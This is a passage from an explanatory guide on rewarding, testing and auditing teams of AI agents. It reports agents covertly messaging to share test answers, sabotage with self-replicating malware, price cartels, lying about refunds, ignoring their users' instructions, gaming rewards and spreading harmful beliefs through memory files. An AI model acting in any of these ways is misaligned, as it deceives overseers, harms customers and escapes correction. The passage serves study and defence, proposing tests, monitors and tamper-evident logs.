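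OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how this could have happened. The company trains its models to hand work to subagents and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found other ways to communicate during training. One agent might leave a note in shared storage for its own use, and another might find it and realise it could reply. An agent could then ask others for the answers to its test questions. Training reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI believes began as a generalisation from tasks where collaboration was allowed and useful.

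After the attack, OpenAI looked for this behaviour by reviewing the agents' written reasoning. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This is consistent with OpenAI's explanation, but also with agents discovering the channels by chance and learning to use them because shared answers raised their scores. A better test would be to train a comparable model without the collaboration tool and see whether the same behaviour appeared. METR and Redwood Research (2026) investigated the attack independently but excluded the earlier incidents in training, so they did not test the explanation either. The further claim that subagent training caused deference is plausible but has less evidence.

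OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which amounts to raising $q$ in the calculation above. If one instruction in 20 is bad, an agent that follows every instruction loses an average of five points, and checking becomes worthwhile. This works only if the score reflects the harm done by following bad instructions.

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that when agents have a limited number of tokens or turns, team rewards also favour short messages, which people may find harder to read. Training would then make the team harder to supervise even if no agent was trying to hide anything.

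### Training only the orchestrator

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training only one member of the team, as the AI company Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an orchestrator that learns to create subagents and give them parts of a task, while the subagents stay frozen, meaning that training does not change them. The report gives two reasons for this, unstable training and the difficulty of credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to the joint result. Knowing whether the final answer is correct is not enough to tell which subagents did their part well. Training treats the frozen subagents' work as something the orchestrator observes, like the output of any other tool.

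The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, measures the result of the whole task. Moonshot added the other two to correct unwanted behaviour. An orchestrator may end up doing everything itself, which the report calls serial collapse, so $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards it for creating subagents. But it can then collect that reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that subagents complete. An orchestrator could still exploit both terms by handing out many trivial subtasks, so Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, and by the end only the result is rewarded.

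Moonshot also limits the time a task may take, measured in critical steps. At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents then take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents have taken 53 steps altogether. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps reduces the count to 16. Adding five idle subagents does not change it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes the measure as penalising this kind of false parallelism. That seems too strong, because idle subagents add no critical steps, so the measure gives the orchestrator no reason to create or avoid them.

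*Kimi K2.5*, which Moonshot AI published with the model, reports better results for the team than for a single agent. On BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, a single agent scored 60.6% and the team 78.4%. Better management of its limited memory raised the single agent's score to 74.9%, so a team was not needed for much of the gain. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many pieces of information, the single agent scored 72.7% and the team 79.0%. These figures do not separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having more agents. The survey found no other company that had disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning, and notes that outsiders lack the detail to reproduce Moonshot's work.

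For the billing team, this approach would prevent the testing agent from learning to skip tests to raise the team's score. But the orchestrator could still learn to raise the score by giving the tests to a lenient subagent, or by asking for them too late to run them all.

### Rewarding each agent's contribution

Instead of giving everyone the same reward, developers can try to reward each agent for what it added. There are three standard ways to calculate this. A difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had without the agent. If $v(N)$ is the score of the whole team $N$, agent $i$ receives

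$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

A counterfactual baseline keeps the agent in the team but compares its action with the others it might have taken. Foerster and colleagues proposed this method in 2018. Let $Q$ be the team's expected score, given the history $\mathbf{h}$ and everyone's actions. Agent $i$'s credit for the action $a_i$ is then

$$A_i = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, (a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}))$$

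where $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay the same. Suppose the testing agent runs the refund test 75% of the time, for an expected score of 80, and skips it 25% of the time, for an expected score of 40. The baseline is 70, so running the test earns 10 points of credit and skipping it earns −30.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have come together:

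$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is any group without agent $i$, and $n$ is the number of agents in the full team. Leave the billing team's orchestrator aside and suppose the coding agent alone would score 40. It would score 70 with the testing agent, 60 with the reviewing agent and 80 with both. Any group without the coding agent scores 0, because there is nothing to test or review. There are six possible orders:

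| Order of joining | Coding agent adds | Testing agent adds | Reviewing agent adds |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| coding, testing, reviewing | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| coding, reviewing, testing | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| testing, coding, reviewing | 70 | 0 | 10 |
| testing, reviewing, coding | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| reviewing, coding, testing | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| reviewing, testing, coding | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 61.7 | 11.7 | 6.7 |

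Apart from rounding, the Shapley values add up to the team's score of 80. The difference rewards are 80 for the coding agent, 20 for the testing agent and 10 for the reviewing agent, which add up to 110. This total exceeds the team's score because removing the coding agent also removes what the other two added to its work. That would be a problem when dividing an 80-dollar payment, but training rewards do not have to add up to the team's score.

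If an agent cannot change the score the others would get without it, anything that raises its difference reward raises the team's score by the same amount. This makes difference rewards useful for training, but the condition is easy to break. Suppose the reviewing agent keeps its notes on refunds to itself, so that the other two would score only 50 without it instead of 70. The team's score is still 80, but the reviewing agent's difference reward rises from 10 to 30, and its Shapley value doubles to 13.3. Both methods would therefore reward the agent for making the others more dependent on it.

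Difference rewards can also discourage redundancy that makes a team safe. Suppose the testing and reviewing agents could each catch the refund fault, so that the coding agent scores 80 with either or both of them, but 40 alone. Removing one checker leaves the score at 80, so each receives a difference reward of 0, although removing both would lower the score by 40. Shapley values give each checker 6.7.

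The drawback of Shapley values is that they require scores for so many groups. For the full billing team of four, a developer needs scores for 15 groups, compared with five for difference rewards. With 100 agents, the developer would need more than $10^{30}$ scores instead of 101. In practice, developers have to sample some of the groups or find a substitute.

Zhang and colleagues made three changes to repair the lazy agents in ReMA. They rewarded steps for their influence, which they estimated by removing each step from the history, measuring how the probability of the next step changed, and averaging the results over steps with similar meanings in different attempts. They also stopped dividing by the number of turns, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. The repaired 7-billion-parameter team averaged 58.43% on the seven benchmarks, compared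 with 55.08% for the single agent. On one of them, OlympiadBench, the team scored 52.34%. Its score fell to 45.31% without the influence reward, and to 47.85% when they restored the division by turns.

These results suggest that rewarding contributions can make agents take part. But a misleading step also has a strong influence if the other agent follows it, so influence is not the same as usefulness. In mathematics, where a program can check the answer, the reward for the final answer limits how much an agent can gain from misleading steps. That reward would be a weaker safeguard in work that is harder to score.

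The Cooperative AI Foundation predicts that agents rewarded for their apparent contributions will exaggerate them, and will disguise their work so that others cannot take the credit. Its example is a group of research agents that can all see one another's changes to a shared program. In the billing team, the testing agent might find the refund fault on Monday but wait until Thursday to report it, when the discovery would look more impressive. The coding agent might hide a colleague's repair inside a large change of its own.

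A reviewing agent rewarded only for accepted work can also lose points by rejecting faulty work. Suppose it receives its Shapley value, 6.7 points, for each change it accepts and nothing for each change it rejects, and three of the next ten changes contain serious faults. It earns about 67 points if it accepts all ten, but only about 47 if it rejects the faulty ones. If the coding agent repairs a rejected change in time, the reviewing agent gets the points later, but near the deadline it may lose them permanently.

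A difference reward does not solve this. Suppose the reviewing agent rejects a faulty change just before the deadline, so the team scores 0 instead of 70. The agent's reward for the rejection is −70. If the score counted releasing a faulty program as −50, the same rejection would earn the agent 50 points. In this case, how the score is divided matters less than whether it includes the damage to the owner. A separate reward for justified rejections could also help.

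### Rewards for competing

Developers can also give agents separate scores and have them compete. If two coding agents compete to have their version accepted, one can gain by breaking the other's tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave Claude agents in a shared codebase slightly different goals, such as translating a program into two different languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. The conflict came from the agents' instructions, so the experiment shows what agents may do when given opposing goals, but not what competitive training teaches them.

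Competing agents can also gain by cooperating against someone else. Suppose two agents run competing vending machines and pay $1 for each drink. Ninety customers a day buy from the cheaper machine, or split evenly if the prices match. At $2 a drink, each agent earns $45 a day. If they agree to charge $3, each earns $90. An agent that secretly drops its price to $2.90 takes all the customers and earns $171 that day. But if its rival then returns to $2 and it has to follow, it earns $261 over three days, compared with $270 if it had kept to the agreement. Agents scored on their long-term profit therefore have a reason to form a cartel. Raising both prices would help neither agent if they were scored only on which one finished ahead.

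Andon Labs, an AI security company, tests models in a similar setting. In its Vending-Bench Arena, according to Futurism, each agent runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

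According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and training in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8, and the foundation reports that the behaviour disappeared. The explanation makes sense because an agent that learns to expect exploitation may also learn to exploit others first, and business tasks scored on profit give it no reason to treat customers fairly.

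Andon Labs' own results are less clear-cut. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models, but it no longer engaged in the other kinds of misconduct. It also made less money than Opus 4.7, but that does not prove that honesty reduced its earnings. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning at the highest setting forced the model to compress its memory more often, which made it forget things. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

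The comparison between the two models is stronger evidence than OpenAI has for its explanation, because Anthropic removed the suspected cause and most of the behaviour disappeared. It is still not a controlled experiment, since successive models usually differ in other ways too. The misconduct also returned in a later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Either similar training had returned or the behaviour has another source as well.

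TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a run in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails about refunds would save money and tokens, since there was no clear penalty. Someone reading the simulation's rules could have predicted this incentive. But across six runs in the Arena, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Neither model faced a clear penalty, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain why only Opus 5 took advantage of it.

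## Testing the trained team as a group

A description of the rewards helps developers predict what a team might learn, but they still have to watch the team work. Testing each member alone is necessary but not enough, because agents that are harmless alone can do damage together. For example, one agent at a shop might move old customer records to a temporary folder, and another might empty that folder every night. Either could work alone for years without losing anything the shop needs, but together they delete its customer records.

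*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that two agents can each be safe on every input and still form an unsafe system. The paper calls a property compositional if a system has the property whenever all its agents do, so safety is not compositional. Accepting correction is not compositional either, given the proof that agents may each accept correction alone but override a person in a group.

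These proofs show that such groups can exist, but not that they are common. Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents behaved less ethically than one agent alone, also tested a newer model, Opus 4.5. For the business proposals, the gap in ethics scores shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also nearly disappeared when the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. But the gap stayed at 0.14 when they wrote a program to recommend news articles, because single agents and organisations were both more cautious with the new model, by the same amount. They found no general gap for two OpenAI models, one of which, GPT-4.1, already scored low on ethics when it worked alone.

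*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) returned to the sepsis task with teams of one project manager and eight coding agents. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so an average budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 have sepsis, the agents cannot meet both the budget and the safety goal of catching 95% of cases. The share of sepsis cases caught was about 35 percentage points lower for Opus 4.6 teams than for a single agent. It was about 59 points lower for teams of the more capable Mythos Preview, which missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. For Opus 4.1 the difference was only about 5 points. The gap had nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 but was large again with Opus 4.6, although the two studies organised their teams differently. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap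 of the five models, so a developer cannot assume that a result for one model or task will hold for another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for another to handle. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished program for harm, and more likely to ignore or excuse the harm they found. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, but it can leave no agent responsible for the whole program. Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system, and to give one coding agent responsibility for meeting them and permission to change any file. In the billing team, the owner could make the testing agent responsible for the whole payment process, including refunds, instead of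 only the tests it receives.

### A test plan for the billing team

The developer can start by testing each agent alone in its role, with prepared messages standing in for its colleagues. For example, the reviewing agent might receive 50 changes with a skipped test in each. Next, the developer can have one agent do the whole job, have the full team do the same job, and then change one feature of the team at a time.

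Suppose every arrangement gets the same 50 jobs, each containing a fault that breaks refunds, and the developer counts how often the faulty version is ready for release at the end. The results might look like this:

| Arrangement | Faulty versions in 50 jobs |
| :- | :- |
| One agent does the whole job | 4 |
| Full team of four | 15 |
| Full team plus two more coding agents | 17 |
| Reviewing agent runs on another company's model | 6 |
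| Coding and testing agents cannot message each other | 14 |

The team does worse than the single agent. Removing the channel between the coding and testing agents makes almost no difference, so they probably do not need to ask each other to overlook the fault. Replacing the reviewing agent's model helps a lot. The original agents may share a blind spot, or the new model may just be better at reviewing. The developer can find out by running all four agents on the new model. If the failures return, the improvement probably came from mixing models.

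The number of jobs limits what the developer can conclude. The difference between 4 and 15 failures is 22 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 15 and 17 could easily be chance. Detecting rare failures takes far more jobs. If a fault gets through once in 100 jobs, a test of 50 jobs has a 61% chance of missing it, and the developer would need 299 jobs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

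The comparison with a single agent must also be fair. Srinivasan and colleagues ran one version of their single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. Some of their changes to the team also mentioned safety, so this version let them separate the effect of the team's structure from the effect of the reminder. The developer should also score the owner's goal and the harm separately, because speed could raise a team's combined score even while the team breaks refunds.

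The order in which agents act can affect the outcome, so a team that passes a test in one order could fail it in another. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that reordering the agents changed approval rates by as much as 59 percentage points for the small model Llama 3B.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) recommends changing the team's members and how they are arranged, and evaluating everything the agents do together, including their messages. One of its measures is the rate of unsafe actions across the whole team. That would count a skipped test but miss the deletion of the customer records, because neither of the two agents involved broke a rule. The developer also needs to check the result, for example by confirming that every record still exists.

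Some failures take time to appear, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises testing the complete system over many rounds in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment where it will work. Few AI companies report such tests. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the only multi-agent evaluations in the reports companies publish with new models, as of August 2026, were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of Opus 5.

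### What changes as teams grow

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments with larger teams. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all received the same instructions. They shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

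With Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. The independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But about half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable for the number of tokens used.

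Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found nine that the team's much larger search missed. The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison does not show how much the forum helped, because the team was also free to choose where to search. A better test would give 45 agents the same freedom but no forum.

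Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, since one agent's mistake does not spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours, which required them to fit their work together. It tested five models with three sets of instructions. The first told the agents to form teams, the second specified which teams to form, and the third put one agent in charge as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

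Anthropic measured the fraction of the agents' proposed changes that became part of the shared program. This fraction fell as teams grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. The newer models got most of their changes accepted.

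A second measure, code sharing, helps explain the improvement. It is the share of a file that other agents wrote, averaged over an agent's files and weighted towards the files it wrote most of. If an agent wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another, its score is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because their agents mostly avoided conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with substantial sharing. A developer who looked only at accepted changes could mistake agents that avoid one another for agents that cooperate well. All the games were bad, so even high scores on both measures don't guarantee a useful result.

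*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) also found that larger groups had more difficulty coordinating. The agents played a guessing game without seeing one another's guesses, and each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%. If that effect is constant, the odds for a group of 15 are about 37% of those for a group of three. The owner should therefore test a larger team before paying for one, even if the current team works well.

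### When identical agents make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch (a separate copy of the program in which to make changes), and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic saw similar conformity in a test where agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. The agents flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 out of 2.4 million.

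Choosing the same name is a nuisance, but making the same mistake can defeat a team's checks. Suppose three agents check a change and each has a 20% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or 0.8%. If all three always make the same mistake, the chance is 20%, and the second and third checks are worthless. If they act as one half the time and independently the other half, the chance is 10.4%, which is 13 times the figure for independent checks.

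The Cooperative AI Foundation worries about a more serious version, in which something in a shared environment leads many agents into misconduct at once. This could happen without a hidden long-term goal or a plan to act together, so a test that looks for a stable bad goal in each agent could miss the danger. The foundation recommends that monitors, which read the agents' work for signs of misconduct, run on different models from the agents, preferably from another family. That should help, but models from different companies may still miss the same problems if they learned from similar text. The developer should measure how often they miss the same planted faults instead of assuming that they fail independently.

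### Sharing what one agent knows

A group can also fail to use information that one of its members has. Anthropic tested this with a hidden-profile task, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice, while facts that only some members know favour the right one. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted between two options. Claude Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups chose correctly only 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

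Most of these groups did worse than guessing by coin toss, which would have been right 50% of the time. The result is believable because each model made 400 group decisions, and because human groups also tend to discuss what everybody already knows. In the billing team, the shared log might show that the payment tests passed, while only the testing agent knows that refunds failed. A developer can create this situation on purpose and check whether the owner's report mentions the failure.

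Training agents to trust a lone dissenter more would not fully solve the problem, because the dissenter might be wrong or dishonest. In another experiment, Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a careful reader could have identified the liar from its contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Developers should run both kinds of test, because an agent that believes everyone could do well on the hidden-profile task and badly on this one.

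### Agents with incompatible goals

In the Anthropic experiment that led to sabotage between Claude agents, three agents at a time had to translate one program into different languages. None knew at first that the others existed, and every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose.

Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time, and recorded whether and how the conflict ended. In 98% of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene.

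The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some of its runs one agent won by force before reversing what it had done. If the shop had depended on that program, its customers might have been unable to pay in the meantime. A test should therefore record what happens before a truce as well as the truce.

How agents settle a conflict also matters. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would favour it without seeming unfair, and the losing agents gave up the tasks their users had set. This ended the conflict, but the agents themselves had decided whose instructions to ignore. In a real company, agents should take that decision to the people who gave the instructions.

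The agents in this experiment effectively had different users. *Worse Together* (2026) studies such groups directly and reports that giving each user a separate agent can make results worse for the group as a whole. A developer could test the billing team for this by having the accountant's agent ask for the old invoice format while the owner's agents introduce a new one.

### Measuring coordination that leaves no messages

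Agents can coordinate without sending messages, as they did in an Anthropic pricing game, so a developer may need to look for coordination in their choices. Riedl's method does this by measuring synergy, the information about an outcome that several agents' choices provide together but not separately.

Suppose the coding agent chooses at random whether to write prices in dollars or cents, and the testing agent makes the same choice independently. The test passes only if they match:

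| Coding agent | Testing agent | Test |
| :- | :- | :- |
| dollars | dollars | passes |
| dollars | cents | fails |
| cents | dollars | fails |
| cents | cents | passes |

The test fails exactly when the coding agent's choice differs from the testing agent's, a relationship logicians call exclusive-or. Anyone who knows both choices therefore knows the result, but knowing only one does not help to predict it, because the test passes half the time whichever choice that agent makes.

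Mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $C$ and $T$ are the two choices and $R$ is the result, then

$$I(C;R) = 0, \qquad I(T;R) = 0, \qquad I(C,T;R) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The one bit is all synergy. In general, Riedl divides the information that two agents provide into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = U_1 + U_2 + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$

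$U_1$ and $U_2$ are what each agent alone provides, Red is what both provide redundantly, and Syn is what they provide only together. One of Riedl's tests uses this formula to find out whether two agents' present choices jointly predict what the pair will do next. Another looks at the whole group:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's result in round $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s choice in that round. If $S$ is positive, the group's result predicts its next result better than the agents' separate choices can account for. A negative $S$ does not rule out synergy, because when several agents' choices carry the same information, the formula subtracts it once for each agent.

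In Riedl's game, ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many others are playing, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 50 and everyone guesses 6, the total is 60. If everyone then lowers their guess by 2, the total is 40, and if everyone goes back up, it is 60 again. The group can reach 50 if five agents stay at 6 while the other five go down to 4.

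Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each also had a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. In the third, they had personas and were told to think about what the others might do. To check whether the apparent synergy was a coincidence, he shuffled which agent made which guess and, separately, shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another.

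Across all the groups, Riedl found evidence of synergy in every condition. Personas made the agents behave more differently from one another, and the instruction to consider the others increased those differences. The combined choices of three agents clearly predicted the group's next result only when the agents had that instruction. But they predicted it little better than the best pair among the three did, so this was mostly alignment between pairs. Three of the four other models he tried gave similar results, but the small Llama 8B mostly failed to coordinate.

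The evidence that synergy helps is weaker. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often. This fits the game, where agents need both a common aim and different roles.

A developer with one team and a few dozen jobs probably could not use the whole-group test to tell whether that team was coordinating. Only about 3.5% of the individual groups showed a result significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The strong evidence came from combining hundreds of groups.

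*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that developers need information decomposition before they claim that a team is more than the sum of its parts. Better results alone don't show this. If one agent solves a problem 60% of the time, at least one of three independent agents will solve it 93.6% of the time, so a team that can recognise the right answer will beat a single agent without any synergy.

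A developer also can't use synergy to judge whether coordination is good or bad. A coding agent that learns to write whatever will pass lenient tests may coordinate with the testing agent as closely as one that fixes every fault the tests reveal, so the developer would still have to check what happened to refunds.

### How ideas spread through a team

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue, so a group test should also check whether one agent's bad idea spreads to others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. They had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one a belief and a drive to spread it by direct message. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. After 30 turns, another model read each agent's memory file and counted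 the agent as converted only if the file clearly advocated the belief.

Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Both harmless and harmful beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

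The researchers also tested a chain of short conversations. Each agent's memory of a conversation was erased afterwards, so an idea survived only if the agent saved it in a file. If each contact passes an idea on with probability $p$, the idea tends to spread when an agent meets more than $1/p$ others. Ideas that were instructions to take a particular action were passed on in 55% of attempts when an agent had saved them in the file containing its standing instructions, but in only 17% when it had saved them elsewhere. For such an idea to spread, each agent would therefore have to meet about two others in the first case and six in the second. A simple precaution for the billing team is to prevent agents from editing their own standing instructions.

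A short warning about ideas that spread themselves was even more effective, giving agents almost complete protection, including against ideas the researchers tried to design to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded the agent that had contacted them to delete the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, and they found no very successful case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation agrees that the risk seems easy to reduce for now, but suggests that the results might instead reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. The researchers used a program to generate their ideas, and ideas that arise naturally among agents might be more persuasive.

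In the experiments in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes a harmful goal into its own memory, and later agents inherit it. Some goals lasted through 100 unrelated sessions. Having a Claude Opus model audit the memory reduced the rate of spread from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory reduced it only to 11%, because the agents used other files instead. These defences differ from a warning, so the results do not contradict those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, but they suggest that relying on any one defence is risky.

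Warnings probably work best if agents have them from the start. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a belief is harder to remove from a group of agents than to keep out. The developer could test this in the billing team by telling one agent that skipped tests do not matter, and adding the warning before the job in half the runs and midway through the job in the rest.

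### Mixed models, longer runs and real jobs

Most of these experiments used several copies of one model, and Anthropic's used only Claude. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to differ more in their behaviour, because they will have different histories and often run on different models. That should reduce shared mistakes but could make coordination harder, as when agents trained on different driving conventions blocked an ambulance. The developer therefore has to test the mixture of agents that the owner will use.

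The runs were also short. Anthropic's agents had four hours in the conflict experiment and 12 in the game experiment, while a billing team might work for months. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set up another. A test that ended when the first board disappeared would have missed the second. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that harmful values may arise well after an AI system enters use, so checks at the end of training would not necessarily catch them. The developer should repeat the tests regularly, keeping the memory files the agents have built up, and also whenever someone changes a model or its instructions.

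The tasks were artificial too. The sepsis task had no solution that met both goals, and Papadopoulos and colleagues started their coding agents in an almost empty workspace. Such tasks can show whether a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in the owner's shop. To estimate how often, the developer could take last year's real requests, add known faults to some of them, and run the team on a copy of the shop's systems. The copy should include the accountant's import program, because otherwise nobody would notice if the team changed the invoice format.

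## Recording actions and tracing a failure to its source

Even a well-tested team will sometimes fail, and someone then has to find out which agent caused the failure and how. Whether they can depends largely on what the team recorded at the time.

### What the record must hold

Suppose the engineer is investigating why the coding agent deleted a check on Thursday, which stopped refunds from working. A useful entry in the log would have five parts:

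| Part of the record | Thursday's entry | What the engineer can learn |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Identity | coding agent, with its model version and standing instructions | which agent acted, and how to run it again |
| Instruction | the orchestrator's message: "Remove code that nothing uses" | whether another agent asked for the deletion |
| Information relied on | a search that found no other use of the check | whether the agent had reason to think the deletion was safe |
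| Action | the deleted lines and the time | what changed |
| Authority | the engineer's permission to edit payment files | whether the agent was allowed to do it |

Each version of an agent needs its own stable identifier. If the shop installs a new model on Friday and keeps the name "coding agent", questioning the agent the following Monday will not explain what the old version did on Thursday. The record of an agent's permission should come from the system that granted it, because the agent may wrongly believe that it had permission.

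The information an agent relied on is easy to leave out of the record because it takes up the most space. According to *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) showed that investigators trace failures more accurately when they have the full record of a run. In this case, the engineer could use the search result to tell whether the coding agent was careless or the search tool was faulty.

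A log of actions does not directly show what an agent failed to do. If the testing agent never runs the refund test, the log has no entry for it. The engineer can detect the omission only by checking the results against the list of tests the agent was told to run.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit the log, so the log should be on a system where agents can add entries but not change them. Cryptography can also reveal changes made by someone who controls that system. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a different one. If each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it, then

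$$h_k = H(e_k \,\|\, h_{k-1})$$

where $e_k$ is entry $k$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two pieces of text. Altering Thursday's entry changes its fingerprint and every later one.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints. To make this detectable, a separate system signs the latest fingerprint with a secret key and sends a copy to the owner. A rewritten log will not match that copy. Large systems often use a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one remains. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries then takes about 20 fingerprints.

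*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025; revised March 2026) presents a log of this kind for large groups of agents. Each 40-byte record contains the time, the agent, its reward, and fingerprints of what it observed and did. Every 256 steps, a server signs the combined fingerprint and sends it to the agents to check.

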